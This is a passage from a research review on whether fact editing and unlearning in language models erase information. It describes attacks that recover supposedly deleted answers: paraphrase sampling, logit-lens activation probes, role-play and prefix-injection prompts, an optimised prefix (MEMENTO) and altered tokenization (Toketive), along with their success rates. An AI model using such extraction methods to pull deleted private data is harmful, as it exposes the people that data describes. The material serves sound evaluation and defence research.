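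Huang, Zheng and colleagues argue that no editor can store separate answers for different dates at the subject's name, because the states there are almost identical across dates. AlphaEdit's near-perfect scores on GPT-J suggest that this claim is too strong. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of their length, and an edit may be able to use that difference. Alternatively, AlphaEdit's two edits may have merged into one vector from which the later layers could produce the answer for either date, much as PRISM Edit is designed to do.

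In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers used 100 of the CounterFact facts and inserted vectors into layer 8 of Llama while it was running, which changes no weights. With nothing inserted, the model passed the test for the old answer on 92% of the earlier-date questions. With a vector optimised only for the new answer, it passed on 2%. With a random vector of the same length, it passed on 82%, so disturbance alone can't explain the drop to 2%. The weights still held what the model needed to give the old answer, but asking about an earlier date almost never recovered it. An earlier-date question's failure to recover the original answer is therefore almost no evidence that an edit erased it.

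The scoring method can also make a model look better at recalling past facts than it is. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, stored dated facts in small matrices added to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and supplied the current time as numbers instead of text. At times used in training, the model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one on 99% of questions set before a change. In a stricter test, newly trained versions had to write the correct answers for both before and after each change, at an interval left out of training, and got none of the 62 pairs right. Putting the dated records in the prompt instead raised the score to 59 out of 62, and retrieving only the four most relevant records raised it to 62.

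*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes how a model finetuned on an updated fact can write only the new answer but accept both the old and the new one as correct when asked to check them. A questioner who only asks for the mayor's name could therefore miss that the model still accepts the old answer, "John Tory". The questioner would also have to ask about a name that was never correct, to rule out that the model accepts any name.

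### What the old answer means for an earlier date

Whether the old answer is a fault depends on why someone edited the fact.

If the edit was an update, "John Tory" is still the right answer for 2020. Giving that answer is a reversion only when the question is about the present, and losing it for 2020 is a side effect of the edit. The term "original answer" can also be misleading for newer models. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, before any edit, correctly answered 60.8% of two-step questions that depend on the supposedly new facts in MQuAKE-T. Such a model may already store both officeholders, and an edit can only disturb their order.

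If an edit corrected an error, the old answer was never true. El Cerro del Aripo was also the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago in 1990, so "Pierrepont Hill" is a reversion whatever the date. An editor designed to preserve history would wrongly keep the mistake for earlier years. Planted falsehoods resemble corrections, since an attacker will normally want the false answer to hold for every date. The usual form of an edit request, (s, r, o → o*), doesn't show whether the fact changed or the old answer was always wrong. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by giving each fact a start and an end date, and keeps these records in a graph outside the model.

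If an edit was meant to delete a fact, any answer that reveals the fact is a leak, even if the question is about an earlier date. A model that gives a woman's true 2019 address after such an edit has revealed what the edit was meant to remove, and the answer's historical accuracy makes the leak worse. The model should refuse to answer or say it doesn't know. Siavoshian and colleagues also tested deletion, using facts stored in separate, removable units. Removing the units cut recall of those facts from 98% to 1% and left recall of the others at 97%. But the researchers had added all these facts themselves, and facts from a model's original training aren't stored in removable units. They also note that related information might remain recoverable even after a unit is removed.

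Nearly all published tests with earlier dates concern updates. Tests on corrected errors would be easier to interpret, because the answer "Pierrepont Hill" for 1990 would be historically wrong.

### Asking a model to ignore the present

A request to "answer as a historian writing in 2019" combines a date with a role. Interpreting an edited model's answer requires knowing how well unedited models follow such instructions.

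*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o with prompts saying that their knowledge ended at some earlier date. On questions directly about later events, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. When a later event mattered only indirectly, they did so 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, not 2021, because the pandemic had not yet happened. These questions had two options and any switch counted as a success, so the rates may include some switches unrelated to the earlier date.

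In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 900 historical events whose years Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could state correctly. They set the pretended cutoff at or before the year of each event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time on average. This rose to 89.5% when the model first restated its cutoff in a short sentence and then recalled relevant facts from before that date. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped on this test but often made answers worse on questions like the one about the Olympics. Asai and colleagues suspect that it leads the model to bring up later events.

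An edited model told to answer as a historian in 2019 may say "Olivia Chow" because it has lost the earlier answer, John Tory, or because it has slipped out of the role, as the unedited Llama did in more than a quarter of cases. An experimenter could estimate how likely the second explanation is by giving the unedited model the same role and asking about changes of office that it already knows.

### Roles and models trained to forget

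Tests that give an edited model a role to play and then ask about the edited facts are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, in which models are trained to forget a whole subject. Unlike editing, unlearning usually doesn't teach a model a particular new answer, so these results may not carry over to edited facts.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that other researchers had finetuned to forget the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 scored each model's familiarity with the books by looking for details from them in its continuations, and the finetuned model scored 77% lower than the original. Lynch and colleagues tried two prompts on both models, one stating that the model knew everything about Harry Potter and one in which a user said that their grandmother used to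 read them the books and that they were starting to forget the details. The prompts modestly raised the finetuned model's familiarity score, both in absolute terms and relative to the original model's.

Plain trivia questions recovered much more knowledge. Without any role, the edited model answered them about as well as the original. Most of the apparent forgetting came from how the first test measured it, and assigning a role was neither necessary nor especially effective for recovering the facts.

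The researchers also tried the reverse, telling the original model that it knew nothing about Harry Potter. Its familiarity score fell, though not as far as the forgetful model's, even though it had lost no knowledge. *Character-LLM* (2023) trained models to feign ignorance, because models playing historical characters tend to reveal knowledge from outside the character's era. The training used a small set of scenes in which someone presses the character about such knowledge, and the models then feigned ignorance in response to new questions as well. An answer of "I don't know" from a model playing a role is therefore poor evidence that it has forgotten something.

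The later unlearning benchmark *RWKU* (2024) tests whether models have forgotten real people. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as covering 200 people and using nine types of adversarial prompt, including role-play and questions in other languages. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) chose prefix injection, another of the nine, as the most effective. It puts text before the question to steer the reply.

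*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple prompt changes raised accuracy on forgotten material by up to 1,750%. That is an 18.5-fold increase, so the starting accuracy was at most 5.4%, and the final accuracy may still have been modest. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tries a varied set of prompts on each model and uses the score from the prompt that gets the most correct answers. This suits a developer concerned with the strongest attack, but it doesn't show how much assigning a role in the prompt contributes.

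### Memory or invention

Hypothetical prompts, such as "suppose your last update was wrong: what position did he play?", have even less evidence behind them. The system message that told finetuned models they had just learned something false comes close, but it presented the error as a fact, not a hypothetical. Supposing that the update was wrong calls for a different answer, so a cooperative model will give one whether or not it remembers the original fact. If it answers "quarterback" for the edited footballer, that could again be a guess.

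Roles make this problem worse, because inventing things is part of playing a character. A model asked to play a scout who watched the footballer at college might make up a position, a shirt number and a memorable game. The amount of detail doesn't show whether the position came from memory.

One remedy is to end the scene and ask what is really true. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B often takes on a human persona at once when given a role but, when asked directly, seems aware that it is role-playing. By the time the scene ends, however, the conversation contains "quarterback", and the model may repeat the word for that reason alone. Starting a new conversation removes the word but also the role, so the model will probably go back to "midfielder".

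As with neutral challenges, a better control is to ask about facts the model never learned and measure how often the scout names the true position just by guessing.

Changing the scout's date would test whether the model treats a planted falsehood as an update. A player's college position doesn't depend on when someone writes about it, so a scout writing in 2019 and one writing in 2031 should give the same answer. If the first answers "quarterback" and the second "midfielder", the model is responding as if the player had changed position.

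## Extraction with a limited number of guesses

Most of the experiments so far score one reply at a time, but someone who wants the original answer can ask repeatedly and keep a list. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) count an attack as successful if the original answer is among the B candidates the attacker collects, where B is the attack budget.

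They were mainly concerned with private information, and they justify counting a whole list with three situations:

- The attacker can check the answers, as with a password. If an account locks after 20 wrong attempts, a list of 20 that contains the right password is enough to get in.
- The attacker can use all the candidates at once, for example by sending abusive messages to every email address on the list.
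- The attacker is a regulator or the person the data describes, and already knows the answer. Someone who asked for her work address to be deleted may not accept that it is gone if the model still reliably produces it among 20 addresses.

For N edited facts, the success rate is

AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[oᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

Here Cᵢ is the list collected for fact i, and the bracketed term is 1 if the list contains the original answer oᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. With B = 1, this is the usual test of a single reply. With a larger B, the rate can overstate the attacker's chance of learning the answer, because an attacker who has 20 equally plausible candidates and no way to check them will pick the right one only one time in 20.

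### Four paraphrases, five samples each

The black-box attack relies on two weaknesses. An edit carries over to most but not all rewordings of a prompt, and a model's randomly sampled replies vary. The attacker prepares R paraphrases and samples S replies to each, so that B = RS. Patil and colleagues tried several ways to split 20 candidates on 100 facts set aside for tuning, and four paraphrases with five replies each worked best.

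For the edited footballer, the 20 replies might be "midfielder" 17 times, "goalkeeper" twice and "quarterback" once. The extraction counts as a success, although nobody doubted the model's answer or mentioned "quarterback".

The main experiments used GPT-J and only facts that it answered correctly before the edit. Among facts with one-token answers, it got 34% right in CounterFact and 25% in zsRE. The unedited model also had to give the original answer a probability of at least 2%. The final samples contained 587 CounterFact facts and 454 zsRE facts, each edited separately.

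The best-known result comes from edits that used ROME to replace the original answer with the word "dummy". With 20 candidates, the paraphrase attack found the original answer for 29% of the CounterFact facts, and an attacker with access to activations found it for 38%. Patil and colleagues designed two attacks of the second kind, both using the logit lens to read word probabilities from the model's intermediate layers. The Head Projection attack takes the four most likely words from each of five layers. The Probability Delta attack uses ten layers and takes the two words whose probability rises most from each layer to the next. Even with a single candidate, Probability Delta succeeded 18% of the time.

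All three attacks levelled off at about 20 candidates, which suggests that some original answers appear readily in samples and others almost never do. If every original answer had the same probability p of appearing in a sample, the success rate after B samples would be 1 − (1 − p)^B. With p = 1.7%, it would be 29% after 20 samples and would keep rising to 82% after 100, rather than levelling off near 29%. The answers that appear readily may be those the model retains best, but they may also just be the most common answers.

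The way the paraphrases were made favoured the attacker. The paraphrasing model rewrote the whole sentence, including the original answer. The researchers then kept the versions that ended with that answer and removed it. A real attacker wouldn't know the answer, and the remaining text could contain a hint. For example, a paraphrase that ends with the word "an" rules out most answers that begin with a consonant.

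### False answers and other defences

Patil and colleagues call the kinds of edit "defences" because each is a way to stop an attacker from getting the original answer. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on GPT-J with CounterFact and 20 candidates. The activation columns give the success rate of the better of the two activation attacks.

| What the edit does | ROME, paraphrases | ROME, activations | MEMIT, paraphrases | MEMIT, activations |
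|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs "dummy" | 29.0% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Installs a false answer | 20.1% | 99.8% | 36.4% | 98.8% |
| Makes the original answer unlikely | 22.8% | 25.4% | 34.1% | 46.2% |
| Does the same for several paraphrases | 29.3% | 60.7% | 41.9% | 61.5% |
| Pushes the original answer down the rankings in intermediate layers | 27.8% | 20.3% | 42.8% | 38.3% |
| Makes intermediate layers as uncertain as possible | 27.9% | 2.4% | 50.8% | 39.0% |

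Edits that install a false answer are the closest to those in the rest of this literature. After these edits, the paraphrase attack found the original answer for 20.1% of facts edited with ROME and 36.4% of facts edited with MEMIT.

MEMIT did worse than ROME against paraphrases for every kind of edit. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading a change over several layers may make it more vulnerable, but note that the MEMIT edits may simply have been weaker. When installing "dummy", ROME achieved 99.6% of the possible increase in that word's probability, compared with 87.5% for MEMIT.

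Small differences in edit strength matter when the attacker can take 20 samples. If the original answer keeps a 4% probability per sample, it has a 56% chance of appearing at least once. This may explain much of the variation between models. After ROME edits that installed false answers, the paraphrase attack succeeded 3.4% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 56.3% of the time on Llama-2-7B, where the edits achieved only 75% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability.

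Some failed edits give a rough upper limit on how many original answers the attack can find. In two runs with another editor, finetuning left GPT-J almost unchanged, but the paraphrase attack found only 75.8% of the original answers. It therefore misses about a quarter of the facts even when the model still has them. The 29% for "dummy" edits is about 38% of that limit, and the 20.1% for false answers is about 27%.

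The near-perfect activation results for false answers are weak evidence that the original answers survive. Probability Delta found 99.8% of the original answers after ROME edits, but only about 97% in the runs where the edit had changed almost nothing. It would be odd for overwriting an answer to make it easier to find. On zsRE, the same attack found 45.1% after ROME edits. The researchers don't explain the difference.

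With both ROME and MEMIT, the paraphrase attack succeeded more often after edits that included paraphrases as a defence than after edits that targeted only the original prompt. The defence worked only when the attacker used exactly the paraphrases included in the edit. Stronger edits lowered the attack's success rate, but they also lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on random facts and 27.8 points on neighbouring ones.

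Defending the intermediate layers didn't solve the problem either. Making them as uncertain as possible cut the success rate of the activation attacks on ROME edits to 2.4%, but the paraphrase attack still succeeded 27.9% of the time.

### What a list of common answers achieves

An attacker can sometimes compile a successful list of guesses without using the model. In an extreme example, a person's mother tongue, more than half the answers in one widely used set of facts are French, as Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) noted in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) puts the share of the most common answer at 60.1% for this relation, 53.7% for religion, 41.7% for playing position and 9.0% for the location of a headquarters.

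Suppose French is the answer to 60% of the mother-tongue facts and the next 19 languages are the answers to another 35%. A list of those 20 languages will contain the right answer 95% of the time. If an attack on an edited model also succeeds 95% of the time with B = 20, the attacker could have done as well without the model.

The same problem affects CounterFact as a whole. Meng and colleagues count 749 different objects in it, with an average of about 60 per relation. If a relation has 60 possible answers, a list of the 20 most common covers at least a third of its facts, and usually more. The paraphrase attack found 29% of the original answers when ROME installed "dummy" and 20.1% when it installed a false answer. An attacker with a list of common answers might therefore have done better than one with access to the edited model. Patil and colleagues used only one-token answers that GPT-J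 already knew, which probably made the facts even easier to guess.

This doesn't mean the models had forgotten the facts. Twenty samples rarely contain 20 different guesses, because a firmly edited model repeats the new answer most of the time. If 18 of the 20 replies are "midfielder", the attacker has at most three different candidates. A fixed list of common answers would work equally well on any edited model, so the 3.4% success rate on GPT-2 XL suggests how much this repetition matters.

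An experimenter who wants to know whether the model helps an attacker should therefore compare the attack with the best list of guesses the attacker could make without the model. Testing whether the model retains the fact still requires a comparison with a model that never learned the fact. Patil and colleagues report neither comparison.

Lucky guesses matter much less for the secrets that motivated the test. If seven digits of a phone number are unknown, 20 random guesses will include the right number 0.0002% of the time, so even a 1% success rate would be strong evidence that the number came from the model. Mother tongues and playing positions are convenient for testing because they are public and easy to score, but they are much easier to guess.

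### Measuring the model's own guesses

A fixed list can underestimate how well a model guesses, because the model can use clues in the question. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have recalled Lindgren's birthplace, or it may only have inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name.

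The never-known facts that serve as a control should therefore also match the edited ones in how much the name gives away, and the attack on them should use the same number of paraphrases and samples. In this invented example, there are 200 facts in each group:

| Relation | Success on facts the model knew | Success on facts it never knew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother tongue | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
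| Headquarters | 30% | 4% | 26 points |

The attack succeeds three times as often on mother tongues as on headquarters, but the headquarters results are much better evidence of memory. With groups of this size, the 5-point difference for mother tongues has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it may not be real. The 26-point difference for headquarters has a margin of about 7 points.

A small difference doesn't mean that few memories survived, though. Suppose that a remembered answer always appears in the list, and that the model guesses the others as often as it guesses facts it never knew. If A is the success rate on known facts and g is the rate on never-known facts, the share of facts that the model remembers is

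m = (A − g) / (1 − g)

This gives 33% for mother tongues and 27% for headquarters. The model may remember about as many mother tongues as headquarters, but guessing hides most of the evidence for mother tongues.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with common answers by calculating accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaging the results. This lowered the score for always guessing the most common answer from 22.0% to 2.2%. The method works well for single guesses but not for long lists. In a relation with 60 possible answers, any list of 20 of them would still score 33%. Researchers would do better to choose relations with many possible answers, or to report results for small guess budgets as well as large ones.

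### Later tests with edited image models

In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to questions about pictures. Their dataset has 500 examples, and they used LoRA to edit LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. When the edits made the original answer unlikely, attacks with 20 candidates recovered 32.0% of the answers by changing the picture, 39.0% by changing the question, and 45.5% by changing both. When the edits installed a false answer instead, changing both recovered 48.5%.

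Training on reworded questions and altered pictures helped more here than training on paraphrases had in 2023. It reduced the success rate of the combined attack from 45.5% to 32.2%. The most effective defence lowered the answer's rank in the model's intermediate layers and reduced the rate to 15.7%. The attacks also succeeded less often on a larger, 13-billion-parameter version of the model.

However, a model might also infer the answer from what the pictures show, because the researchers designed the altered pictures so that the original answer would still be correct. The experiment had no comparison with facts the model never knew, so the 45.5% may include many answers that it inferred or guessed.

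### Comparison with models that never learned the answer

Research on unlearning has come closer to providing the missing control. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) had already shown why a single reply is not enough. A Llama 2 model finetuned to forget Harry Potter appeared to retain no information when judged only by its most likely answers, but random sampling produced correct ones.

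Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how such leaks increase with the number of samples k. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k samples. If each reply simply counts as revealing the answer or not, this is the same as the attack success rate with a budget of k. To estimate it, they draw n = 200 replies per question, count the number c that reveal the answer, and calculate

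1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. If nine of the 200 replies reveal the answer, the estimate is 4.5% for one sample and 62% for 20. Using all 200 replies gives a steadier estimate than drawing a single batch of k.

One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They compared versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained to forget some of these authors with a version retrained without them. An automatic scorer checked whether each reply implied the correct answer. In the table, NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the researchers' own.

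| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE (GradDiff version) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model had never seen the answers, but it "leaked" 62.2% of them in 128 samples. It must have guessed them, unless the scorer accepted some replies that were only vaguely right. Another of the study's datasets includes a question about which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the relevant news articles gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples.

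Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to produce true forgetting, but comparison with the retrained model weakens that conclusion. NPO's rate of 74.5% is only 12.3 percentage points above the retrained model's. BLUR-NPO's rate is below the retrained model's, so its leaks are not evidence that any of the unlearned information remained in the model.

RULE's very low rate isn't what one would expect from ignorance either. The method repeatedly samples the model's replies and trains it not to give the most revealing ones, so the resulting model avoids answers that an ignorant model would often guess. This protects the answers against sampling, but it could also show an attacker which topics someone had tried to remove.

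The sampling settings matter as much as the budget. When Reisizadeh and colleagues had the model choose each word from only the most likely options, which together made up 20% of the probability, drawing more samples hardly increased leaks on TOFU. Two attacks with 20 candidates each are therefore comparable only if they sample in the same way.

Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, directly compared a model's answers after deletion with its answers when it had never known the facts, though he deleted them from an assistant's conversation memory, not from its weights. He asked a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 18 questions about six records, sampling 200 replies to each. With the records in memory, the exact answer appeared at least once for all 18 questions. Telling the model to forget them did not change that count. After deletion, the answer appeared for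 three questions, the same three as when the records had never been in memory. Those answers were probably guessable, so their appearance after deletion was not evidence of a leak.

These results depended heavily on the number of samples. For one question, only nine of the 200 replies contained the exact answer even with the record in memory, so a single reply would usually have missed it.

Matching the never-stored results didn't prove that deletion had removed every trace. Ramesh also tested whether an attacker who could read the answers' probabilities could tell a deleted record from one that was never stored. The attack's scores for each of 16 records ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect discrimination.

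## Recovery by optimised prompts and altered tokenization

The paraphrase attack depends partly on luck, because one of a few rewordings has to fall outside the edit. Two methods from autumn 2026 search for such gaps more systematically. MEMENTO trains a single prefix that makes an edited model favour its original answers, whatever the question. Toketive keeps the wording of the question and changes only how it is split into tokens. Neither method contradicts the model or requires the questioner to supply the answer to the question being asked, so deference can't explain the results, although guessing still might.

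### Training one prefix on many edits

Baser and colleagues tested MEMENTO on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using five locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME. For each combination of model and method, they trained a prefix on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. The edits had worked for 85% to 97% of these held-out facts.

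Training changes only the prefix's 16 vectors, which the network receives before the question, and leaves the model's weights alone. It minimises

L = L_rec + L_pref + 0.1 L_flu + L_dist

Let ℓ(y) be the average log-probability per token of an answer y when the prefix comes before the question. The first two terms are

L_rec = −ℓ(o)

L_pref = −log σ(2ℓ(o) − 2ℓ(o*) − 0.5)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). L_rec falls as the original answer becomes more probable, and L_pref falls as the original answer pulls ahead of the new one. For example, if "quarterback" has a probability of 0.50 and "midfielder" 0.05, L_pref is about 0.02. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is about 5.1.

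L_flu measures how much the prefix changes the model's predictions on ten generic sentences, so it discourages side effects. L_dist measures how much the edited model's next-token probabilities, with the prefix, differ from the pre-edit model's.

For the text-only version, the researchers searched for 16 ordinary tokens, using only L_rec and L_pref. At each step, the search used gradients to choose possible token swaps, tried 256 candidate sequences and moved to the best one. It rejected any sequence that would turn into different tokens when pasted in as text. The search took between 1.4 and 6.3 hours on one processor.

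On average, the trained vectors recovered 80.07% of the held-out facts and the text recovered 49.0%. The table shows averages over the five editors. The last column shows results for vectors trained on one editor's changes and tested on another's.

| Model | Vectors | Text | Vectors, different editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.6% | 52.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-J | 79.2% | 48.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.4% | 46.2% | 80.8% |

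Baser and colleagues don't report how often the edited models gave these answers without a prefix, but the rate was probably low. They followed the setup of *One Mask to Rule Them All*, in which models edited with MEMIT matched the unedited model's top prediction for 14.4% of facts on GPT-2 XL and less than 1% on two newer models.

The vectors worked almost as well when the researchers moved them to another editor, but the five editors are similar. All of them change the same layers of a given model and use MEMIT's procedure to work out what to write there. They differ in how they turn this into a weight change. The study doesn't show whether the same vectors would work after other kinds of editing, such as finetuning on synthetic documents.

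Even a prefix of a single vector recovered the pre-edit fact for 54% to 58% of MEMIT's edits, depending on the model. Adding vectors didn't always help. On Llama 3, recovery reached 85% with eight vectors but fell to 58% with 64.

### What the method requires

The full objective uses gradients, the original and new answers for each training fact, and the pre-edit model's probabilities. The probabilities are not essential for recovery, since the vectors still recovered between 75.5% and 82.5% of MEMIT's edits without L_dist, the term that uses them.

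Without that term, though, the prefix did more damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text, which the researchers measured as perplexity (higher is worse). On GPT-2 XL, the prefix multiplied perplexity by 7.3 without L_dist and by 1.7 with it. Even with the full objective, the prefix nearly doubled perplexity on GPT-J, though it raised it by only 7% on Llama 3.

The finished text prompt needs none of this access. An outsider who doesn't know any of the original answers could try editing facts of their choice in a public copy of the same base model and training a prompt on those. The small loss when the vectors moved between editors suggests this might work. But the researchers report no such test for the text prompts, so the 49.0% applies only when the prompt's training and test facts were edited with the same editor.

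### Recovering a prediction that was never true

Recovery here means matching the pre-edit model's top prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. GPT-2 XL matched it 77.6% of the time, but before any edit it gave the true answer for only 21.7% of facts. If both tests used the same facts, at least 56% of all held-out facts counted as recovered even though the model had not given the true answer before the edit.

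Some of the matches may not be answers, because the top prediction appears to be the next token and models often begin a completion with a word such as "the". One of the study's examples continues "Boeing KC-46 is a product of" with "the Boeing Company". If the edited model predicted "the" after that prompt, it would count as a match even if the model then named another manufacturer.

A specific error that reappears is better evidence of recovery than a true answer that reappears. A prefix trained on true facts might make a model better at finding the truth, but this wouldn't explain why the model repeats its pre-edit mistake on a held-out question. Separate recovery rates for true answers, wrong answers and words like "the" would therefore help.

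### The same prefix on unedited models

The study's most informative control put the trained vectors in front of questions to unedited models. The share of correct answers, as graded by a judge model that read each reply, rose from 35.8% to 55.1%, which suggests that the vectors do more than undo edits.

The researchers ran the same test with the method from *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which removes a fixed set of weights from the edited layers. The table again shows averages over the five editors.

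| Unedited model | Correct normally | With the prefix | With the weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.7% | 35.2% | 11.0% |
| GPT-J | 33.0% | 57.6% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8% | 72.6% | 51.3% |

The prefix raised recall in all 15 combinations of model and editor, and the mask lowered it in 14. Part of MEMENTO's effect therefore comes from improving recall in general rather than from reversing edits. The mask recovered fewer pre-edit predictions (73.1% on average), but improved recall can't explain them, so in that respect they are cleaner evidence that information survives editing.

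There are at least three ways in which a prefix could raise recall in an unedited model.

The prefix could make the model answer straight away. Under a stricter test that required the reply to begin with the reference answer, the average rose from 21.1% to 50.9%, a larger gain than in the judge's scores. Without the prefix, many correct answers came later in the reply or were worded differently. Ordinary demonstrations can have a similar effect, as Ma and colleagues found with an unedited Llama 2.

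It could also help the model reach facts that it stores but normally fails to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models store nearly all the facts it tested, yet fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. Letting the models think first reduced the failure rate to 11–12%. MEMENTO's models are much smaller, so they may lack more of the facts, but some of their gain could come from better recall of facts they already store.

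Finally, the prefix could carry information from its own training facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found this problem in an earlier method that also trained vectors to draw facts out of a model. Their vectors raised the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. But when they trained vectors for a network with random weights, which held no facts, it also gave some correct answers. The vectors mostly made it give the most common answer for each type of question.

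Other answers could be guessed from names. A simple classifier that had seen only the training facts could predict 62.0% of manufacturers, partly because names such as Chevrolet Impala include the manufacturer. Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the test facts into those they could predict from the training data and those they couldn't. The vectors raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the predictable facts, and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the rest. Most of the improvement was on facts that could be guessed, but the smaller gain on the rest suggests that the vectors also drew out some real knowledge. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this field, also leaves open whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into the model.

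MEMENTO may have the same problem. If it used the same facts as the corresponding experiment in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, the training and test sets covered the same ten relations, and the 1,000 training facts had only 174 different answers. Sixteen vectors contain between 25,600 and 65,536 adjustable numbers, more than enough to store the common answers. The text prompt can store far less, because sixteen tokens carry at most about 270 bits, roughly 34 characters of plain text. Its lower recovery rate is therefore harder to attribute to stored answers, though the text could still steer a model towards answers it already tends to give.

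Baser and colleagues don't test the prefix on a network with random weights, on relations missing from the prefix's training, or on facts that the model never knew. A prefix trained only to improve recall in unedited models would also be a useful comparison. If it reversed as many edits as MEMENTO's prefix, the method would need no special information about editing. If it reversed far fewer, the difference would measure how much MEMENTO's prefix had learned about the edits themselves.

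The recall results are also hard to reconcile with the headline recovery rate of 84%. With the prefix trained on MEMIT edits, the unedited Llama 3 began its reply with the reference answer for 71.8% of facts, compared with 29.1% without the prefix. The prefix must therefore have changed the model's top prediction for at least about 43% of facts, apart from the few cases where two answers share a first token. An edited model that responded to the prefix in the same way could match the unedited model's predictions without the prefix for at most about 57% of facts.

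The two tests may have used different facts, or the edited model may have responded differently to the prefix. Both the edited and unedited models may also have had the prefix in the recovery test. The 84% would then mean that the prefix makes them agree, not that it restores the answers users saw before the edit.

### Splitting the same text into unusual tokens

Toketive needs no training and no list of original answers. It uses the fact that the text a model reads can usually be split into tokens in many ways. The word "cat", for example, could be one token, or "c" followed by "at". A tokenizer always picks the same standard split, so a model sees only standard splits in training.

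Many models still perform well when text is split into tokens in non-standard ways. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks using randomly chosen token splits. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%.

Splitting the subject's name into unusual tokens changes the key, the internal vector that triggers the edit, and this may weaken the edit's effect. If the network still recognises the subject, the original answer can then return.

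In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) measured how often altered tokenization recovers the original answer. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 8 or 13 billion parameters on six datasets, using the five editors from the MEMENTO study and one unlearning method. They kept only facts that the model answered correctly before editing or unlearning, and split each question into tokens in 30 random ways. On average, 38.6% of these splits produced the original answer. The rate ranged from 19.7% to 58.9%, depending on the model, method and dataset.

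Unusual splits also confuse unedited models, so 100% was never possible. The researchers show this for Llama 3 and a set of questions about real authors:

| Reply to an unusual split | Before the edit | After a MEMIT edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 70.1% | 43.8% |
| New answer | – | 29.7% |
| Neither | – | 26.5% |

Under unusual splits, the edit therefore removed the original answer in little more than a third of the cases where the model would otherwise have given it. This is stronger evidence of a surviving memory than most experiments with doubt or persuasion provide, because the text of the question doesn't change, it doesn't contain the answer, and nobody disputes the model's reply.

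The models may have guessed some of the original answers. In one example, AlphaEdit had changed a model's answer for the author of *1984* to George R.R. Martin. One unusual tokenization brought back George Orwell, but another produced Michael Moorcock, a different British novelist. The study has no comparison with facts the models never knew, so it can't show how many original answers were lucky guesses.

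### Ranking the candidates

Toketive uses these bypasses to search for one particular original answer. It first runs the question with the standard split and records the model's reply and its internal state at the end of the subject's name. It then tries other splits and chooses between them by how similar their internal states are to the recorded one. A split that is too similar may still trigger the edit, while one that is too different may no longer identify the subject. The search collects up to 50 suitable replies, discards those containing the new answer and ranks the remaining answers by how often they appear.

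The original answer came first in this ranking for 60.9% of facts and was among the top five for 74.5%. Counting the top five is similar to allowing an attack budget of five, except that the attacker has to generate many more replies to build the list. These rates are much higher than those of the earlier paraphrase attack with 20 candidates, but the models, facts and editors were different. Discarding the new answer also helps, because its repetitions no longer take up places on the list.

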